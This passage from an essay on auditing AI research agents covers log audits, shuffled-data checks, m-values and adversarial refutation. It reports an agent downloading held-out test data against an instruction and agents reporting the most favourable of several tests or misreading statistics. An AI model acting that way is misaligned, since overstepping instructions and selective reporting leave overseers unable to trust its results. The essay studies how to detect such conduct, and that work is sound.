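With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the logs and code raised this to 74%. The researchers had planted some of the failures by hand. The auditor was a small model from 2025, so a current one would probably do better.

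An accuracy of 74% is still too low to establish whether a particular paper has a given failure. If one paper in ten had the failure, only about 23% of the papers this auditor flagged would really have it. Its clean verdicts would be more useful, since only about 3% of the papers it cleared would have the failure. If the auditor had access to only the paper, a clean verdict would lower the risk only from 10% to 9.6%.

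### What the log has to contain

A newer test suggests that the way the log is organised matters a lot. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims that their system, DiscoveryAgent, had made in its work on classifying stars, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor built on GPT-5.6-Sol then looked for the altered claims. They measured its performance by F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that were in fact altered. The auditor scored 0.965 with the system's log but 0.268 with the report alone, which means that without the log it missed most of the altered claims.

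The auditor did less well with logs from other systems, even when they contained the evidence. One altered report no longer included the warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors who could have noticed the omission missed it, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave human reviewers one hour to find planted errors in a paper. Those with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while those who could also question an audit agent with access to the log found 3.5. Each group had only four reviewers, and the researchers were testing their own system. The audit agent also found a real problem when it discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite an instruction not to, and it identified the round in which this happened. The researchers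 went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

These audits compare a report with a log, so an agent that ran a bad analysis and described it accurately would pass. Even accurate reporting is hard to achieve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a system that links every claim to its sources, code and experiments. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of the claims it accepted still had an unresolved mismatch, a smaller share than in each of three other systems.

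To judge how an agent selected its result, an overseer also needs to know what else the agent could have chosen. *ProbeAudit* (2026) proposes that an agent declare its candidate experiments, its measure of success and its budget before it sees any results. If the log contains only the winning experiment, nobody can tell a well-supported choice from a lucky one. For data analysis, the log should also include every chart and summary table the agent looked at.

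The program that runs the agent should write this log, so that the agent can't leave anything out, and someone has to keep it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing reasoning traces, intermediate data and code "at least temporarily". Temporary storage may not be enough, since it took twenty years to correct the claim that aspirin prevents strokes only in men.

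### Running the agent on noise

An overseer can learn from a log what an agent did on one dataset, but not what it would have reported if there had been nothing to find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, measured this for OpenAI's Codex on 11 published datasets. The agent answered a yes-or-no question about each dataset on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). It analysed each real dataset 100 times and shuffled versions of it another 100 times. In each run, the researchers also made a small change that shouldn't affect a careful analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or stating a belief about the answer.

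They then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the agent's average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check measures how similar the answers on real and shuffled data are. If f(x) and g(x) are the two distributions of answers, the overlap is

∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx,

which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2. Six of the 11 datasets show the range of results.

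| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do students give better-looking teachers higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
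| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Do children copy others differently by culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks, so a positive conclusion was not well supported in the other six. The agent's average answer was no in five of those six, so they don't amount to six false discoveries. But a user normally runs an agent once, and each dataset had at least one run that answered yes, so a user could still get an unsupported positive result.

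Rewolinski and colleagues examined the cases where the agent reported a strong effect in shuffled data and saw two main reasons. Sometimes the agent misread its own statistics. In one run on the shuffled affairs data, the p-values for the effect of having children were 0.78 and 0.87, yet the agent answered 80. In other runs it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable result. With shuffled data on how fast chimpanzees crack nuts, it tested age, sex and help from another chimpanzee, found only sex significant (p = 0.012) and answered 60. Three independent tests on shuffled data have a 14% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 0.05 level.

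Asking an agent how sure it is doesn't replace these runs. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the true rate at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would be most useful.

Both checks can miss a chance finding because all 100 runs on the real data use the same sample. Suppose a useless treatment looks good by chance in one trial, with p = 0.01. Nearly every run on that trial would find a benefit and nearly every run on shuffled data would not, so the claim would pass both checks. To rule out chance, the overseer has to compare the strength of the reported result with the best result from each shuffled search, as described earlier. None of these tests would detect confounding.

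A comparison with pure noise can also be too easy to pass. When the researchers used comparison data in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation, the red-card and mortgage questions no longer passed. A school deciding whether to hire more teachers might prefer this stricter comparison, because a tiny effect wouldn't justify the cost.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

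Even an agent that ignores noise can choose an odd analysis. The m-value of Miao and colleagues measures how extreme a result is among the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. Let t be the reported result, such as a z-score, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a pool of defensible ones. Then

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

Unlike a p-value, an m-value measures how extreme a result is compared with the results of other analyses of the same dataset. An m-value of 0.04 means that 2% of the analyses in the pool gave results at least as extreme in the same direction, with that 2% doubled to allow for both directions.

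Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues sample them with AI agents, a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, 60 agents produced the 4,392 specifications described earlier for about $100. The middle 95% of the z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

They then placed 897 results from 42 human teams in this distribution. Of these results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same pool. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of those in the agents' pool.

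Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but other explanations are possible. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried. An AI reviewer had also corrected faulty standard errors in the agents' analyses. If some human teams made the same mistakes and nobody corrected them, their z-scores would be too large and would end up in the tails without any selective reporting.

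An unusual analysis may also be the right one. The agent that studied eye patients left out the same 184 eyes in run after run, so an analysis that correctly kept them would have been unusual. Conversely, if every analysis of a health survey misses the same confounder, the biased result is typical and gets a reassuring m-value.

The value of m also depends on which analyses the agents sample. Suppose a result as high as the reported one appears in 1% of specifications that measure the stock of immigrants and in 10% of those that measure the flow. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, m is 0.11. If 90% of the pool uses stocks, m is 0.038, and the same claim looks suspicious. A user who wanted a claim to look normal could choose agents that favour similar analyses. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their pool with a different company's agent, and the two versions agreed on whether m was below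 0.05 for 93% of the human results. This is encouraging, but the 7% on which they disagreed is about half the size of the group the original pool flagged.

A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that analysis, and a good answer should be enough for the overseer to accept the result. For example, the analyst might explain that nearly all the other analyses omit certain patients by mistake. Rejecting every result with a low m-value would reward agents for doing what other agents do.

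### Asking an agent to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that every claim from an agent should come with a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it took time they preferred to spend on the next paper. An agent can produce an analysis and attempt to refute it with almost no effort from the researcher, so there is less excuse for leaving the refutation out.

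In a demonstration of how easily agents produce opposite conclusions, two agents analyzed the same NHANES data on vitamin D and depression. One was asked to find a link and the other to find none. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

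But these results hardly conflict. The second agent's analysis was less precise, and its interval, converted to the same units, runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. An agent can appear to refute a true claim by choosing a weak test. Accepting that refutation is the same mistake as concluding that a drug fails in women because the effect was significant only in men. An attempted refutation should therefore count against a claim only if the test could have detected the effect, and a claim should get credit for surviving only if the test could have shown it to be false.

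Before the agent runs each test, the overseer should ask it to write down which result would count against the claim. A good test checks for something that should be true if the claim is false. For example, if a new drug appears to prevent infections, the agent could check whether the patients who got it already had fewer infections the year before.

Fa and Culjak would go further and treat everything an agent finds without an experiment as a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion. They point out that even POPPER, which tests hypotheses in sequence, only analyses existing data. Their rule would be a sensible default for biology, where many claims can be tested in a laboratory. It seems too strict for questions about past recessions or the harms of smoking, where a randomised experiment is impossible or unethical but the combined evidence can still be very strong.

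### What authors and journals would have to do

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that human authors must be responsible for these checks, because current agents can't take moral responsibility for their work. They say authors have a duty to supervise the agent, disclose what it did, and answer for the research after publication. They suggest treating the agent like a graduate student who will make some mistakes. In their view, publishing an agent's output without reviewing it would be reckless, and under US rules recklessness can be enough for a finding of research misconduct.

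They also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, so that people could trace a recurring error to the system that made it. This would have been useful in the case of the 184 missing eyes. But companies keep updating their models, so it isn't obvious when an agent has become a different one.

*AI and authorship*, a set of publication norms, asks for the name and version of the tool, its provider, the dates of use and the tasks it performed. It also requires human authors to verify the data, code and statistical claims. These requirements are useful, but none of the disclosures shows how many analyses the agent ran, so a paper could meet them all and still report only the best result from a thousand analyses.

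The proposals for journals would do more about that. Luo and colleagues want journals to require complete logs and code with every paper from an automated system, and to audit what they receive. Fa and Culjak want a package that reviewers can run, so that a reviewer's own agent can try to refute the main claim. A one-line disclosure of the number of specifications tried would be easy to add to both.

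An overseer should also ask who has the time and skill to check the result, since naming a responsible author achieves little if that person can't read the code. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap" and suggests that research institutions may need specialists in validating AI.

### One claim from start to finish

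To see how the checks work together, suppose an agent searches the records of 200 schools, half of which chose to offer free breakfasts. It reports that the breakfasts reduce absence by 1.8 days a year more among pupils who live over 3 km from school than among other pupils (standard error 0.5, p = 0.0003).

At this point the claim is exploratory, however small the p-value. The overseer asks for the log and finds 240 interaction tests, covering 60 characteristics and four outcomes. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, so the result narrowly fails and the claim remains exploratory. Nobody had predicted that distance would matter, which would also count against the claim under ICEMAN.

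Many of those tests overlap, so Bonferroni may be too strict. The team fixed the prompt and the budget before the search, so it can repeat the whole procedure. It builds 199 versions of the data in which breakfasts help every pupil equally and lets the agent search each one. In seven of them the best result is at least as strong as the real one, so the corrected p-value is (7 + 1)/200 = 0.04. The team also samples other defensible analyses, and 8% of them give a difference of 1.8 days or more, so m is 0.16. The result is now hard to explain by the search alone, and the analysis isn't unusual. But the schools chose whether to offer breakfasts, so something else about them could be responsible. The overseer keeps the label "exploratory" until someone has tried to refute the claim.

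A second agent proposes two tests. If the schools already differed, distant pupils should have had better attendance the year before the breakfasts began. The difference that year was −0.1 days, with an interval from −0.9 to 0.7, which is precise enough to rule out an earlier difference of 1.8 days. The agent also finds that 60 of the schools got a new bus route in the year the breakfasts began. Without those schools, the difference falls to 1.5 days, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.7. The claim has passed both tests, although with a smaller and less certain estimate, and the overseer now calls it supported.

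The team next tests the claim on new data. Because of the winner's curse, it assumes that the true difference is only half the original estimate, or 0.9 days. Detecting that with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.32, and therefore about 480 schools. Another region is introducing breakfasts and has funds for half of its schools, so it chooses them by lottery. The team registers one hypothesis, one outcome and one test. The difference is 0.8 days, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.4, which confirms the claim at less than half its original size. If the interval had run from −0.4 to 0.8, the original claim of 1.8 days would have been wrong, and the overseer should also have withdrawn the label "supported".

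### Where the clinical model doesn't fit

It was lucky that this example had a lottery to randomise assignment. Clinical trials routinely randomise patients, so an investigator who finds a treatment effect mostly has to worry about chance and selection. Agents often search data from settings without random assignment, where confounding can survive every check except the last one. Copying only medicine's rules on multiplicity would therefore solve less of the problem than medicine did.

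Drug companies also need permission to sell a drug, and the regulator can refuse until it has seen the protocol and all the relevant trials. No one has to approve a correlation before it is published or used. A journal can demand logs, but researchers can submit the paper elsewhere or post it online. A company that uses an agent's finding to set prices or screen job applicants may never show it to outsiders.

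In a trial, the sponsor usually holds the data and can keep the results hidden until the analysis plan is final. Anyone can download NHANES, so no one can count the tests that other people's agents have run on it. An organisation that controls a dataset could withhold part of it, run submitted tests on that part, and publish a record of every attempt. This would restore some of a trial's safeguards, but it is impossible for data that are already public.

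Logs can be incomplete even when everyone is honest. They don't include a scientist's earlier look at the same data, or anything the model learned about the results during training. A dishonest user can also delete whole runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. Trial records have similar gaps, but a trial leaves traces in many places, such as hospitals, ethics committees and public registries, whereas a computer run may leave none.

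An overseer can measure an agent's rate of false discoveries by having it analyse a thousand trials of a useless drug, wiping its memory after each one, and counting how often it reports a benefit in some subgroup. Nobody could do this with human investigators such as the PRAISE team, which is partly why medicine had to rely on checklists like ICEMAN.

### How much checking is worth paying for

The computer checks are fairly cheap. One of Miao and colleagues' agents fit 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68. At that price, 199 reruns on altered data would cost about $330, and the m-value would cost another $100. Longer searches cost much more, and Rewolinski and colleagues say that expense limited their tests to one main agent. They found that five to ten runs on real data were enough to classify eight of their 11 datasets, while the mortgage question needed about 100. So it makes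 sense to start with a few runs and add more only if the answers disagree.

The larger burden is on people's time. Resnik and colleagues consider the objection that close supervision defeats the purpose of an agent that can work alone. They reply that efficiency shouldn't come before rigour, and that agents are too new and make too many mistakes to work without close supervision. That is a good argument for checking claims people will rely on, but a weaker one for supervising every step of an exploration, since most steps will lead nowhere.

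Computer checks can also save money by reducing the number of replications. In the earlier example, an agent that tested 10,000 hypotheses reported 545 findings, of which 50 were true. Suppose the checks remove 80% of the false findings and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 144 findings to replicate, of which 45 are true. The share of true findings rises from 9% to 31%, but five true findings are lost. These removal rates are guesses, and a team should measure them on simulated data before relying on them.

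Whether losing five discoveries is acceptable depends on what the findings are for. An engineer who asks an agent why a number looks odd can check the suggestion in minutes, so demanding a log audit and 199 reruns would waste more time than the occasional false lead. A chemist with a cheap laboratory test might also prefer to test all 545. But if a finding would change which patients get a drug, an error could harm people for years before anyone notices, so even a claim that has passed every computer check should wait for new data.
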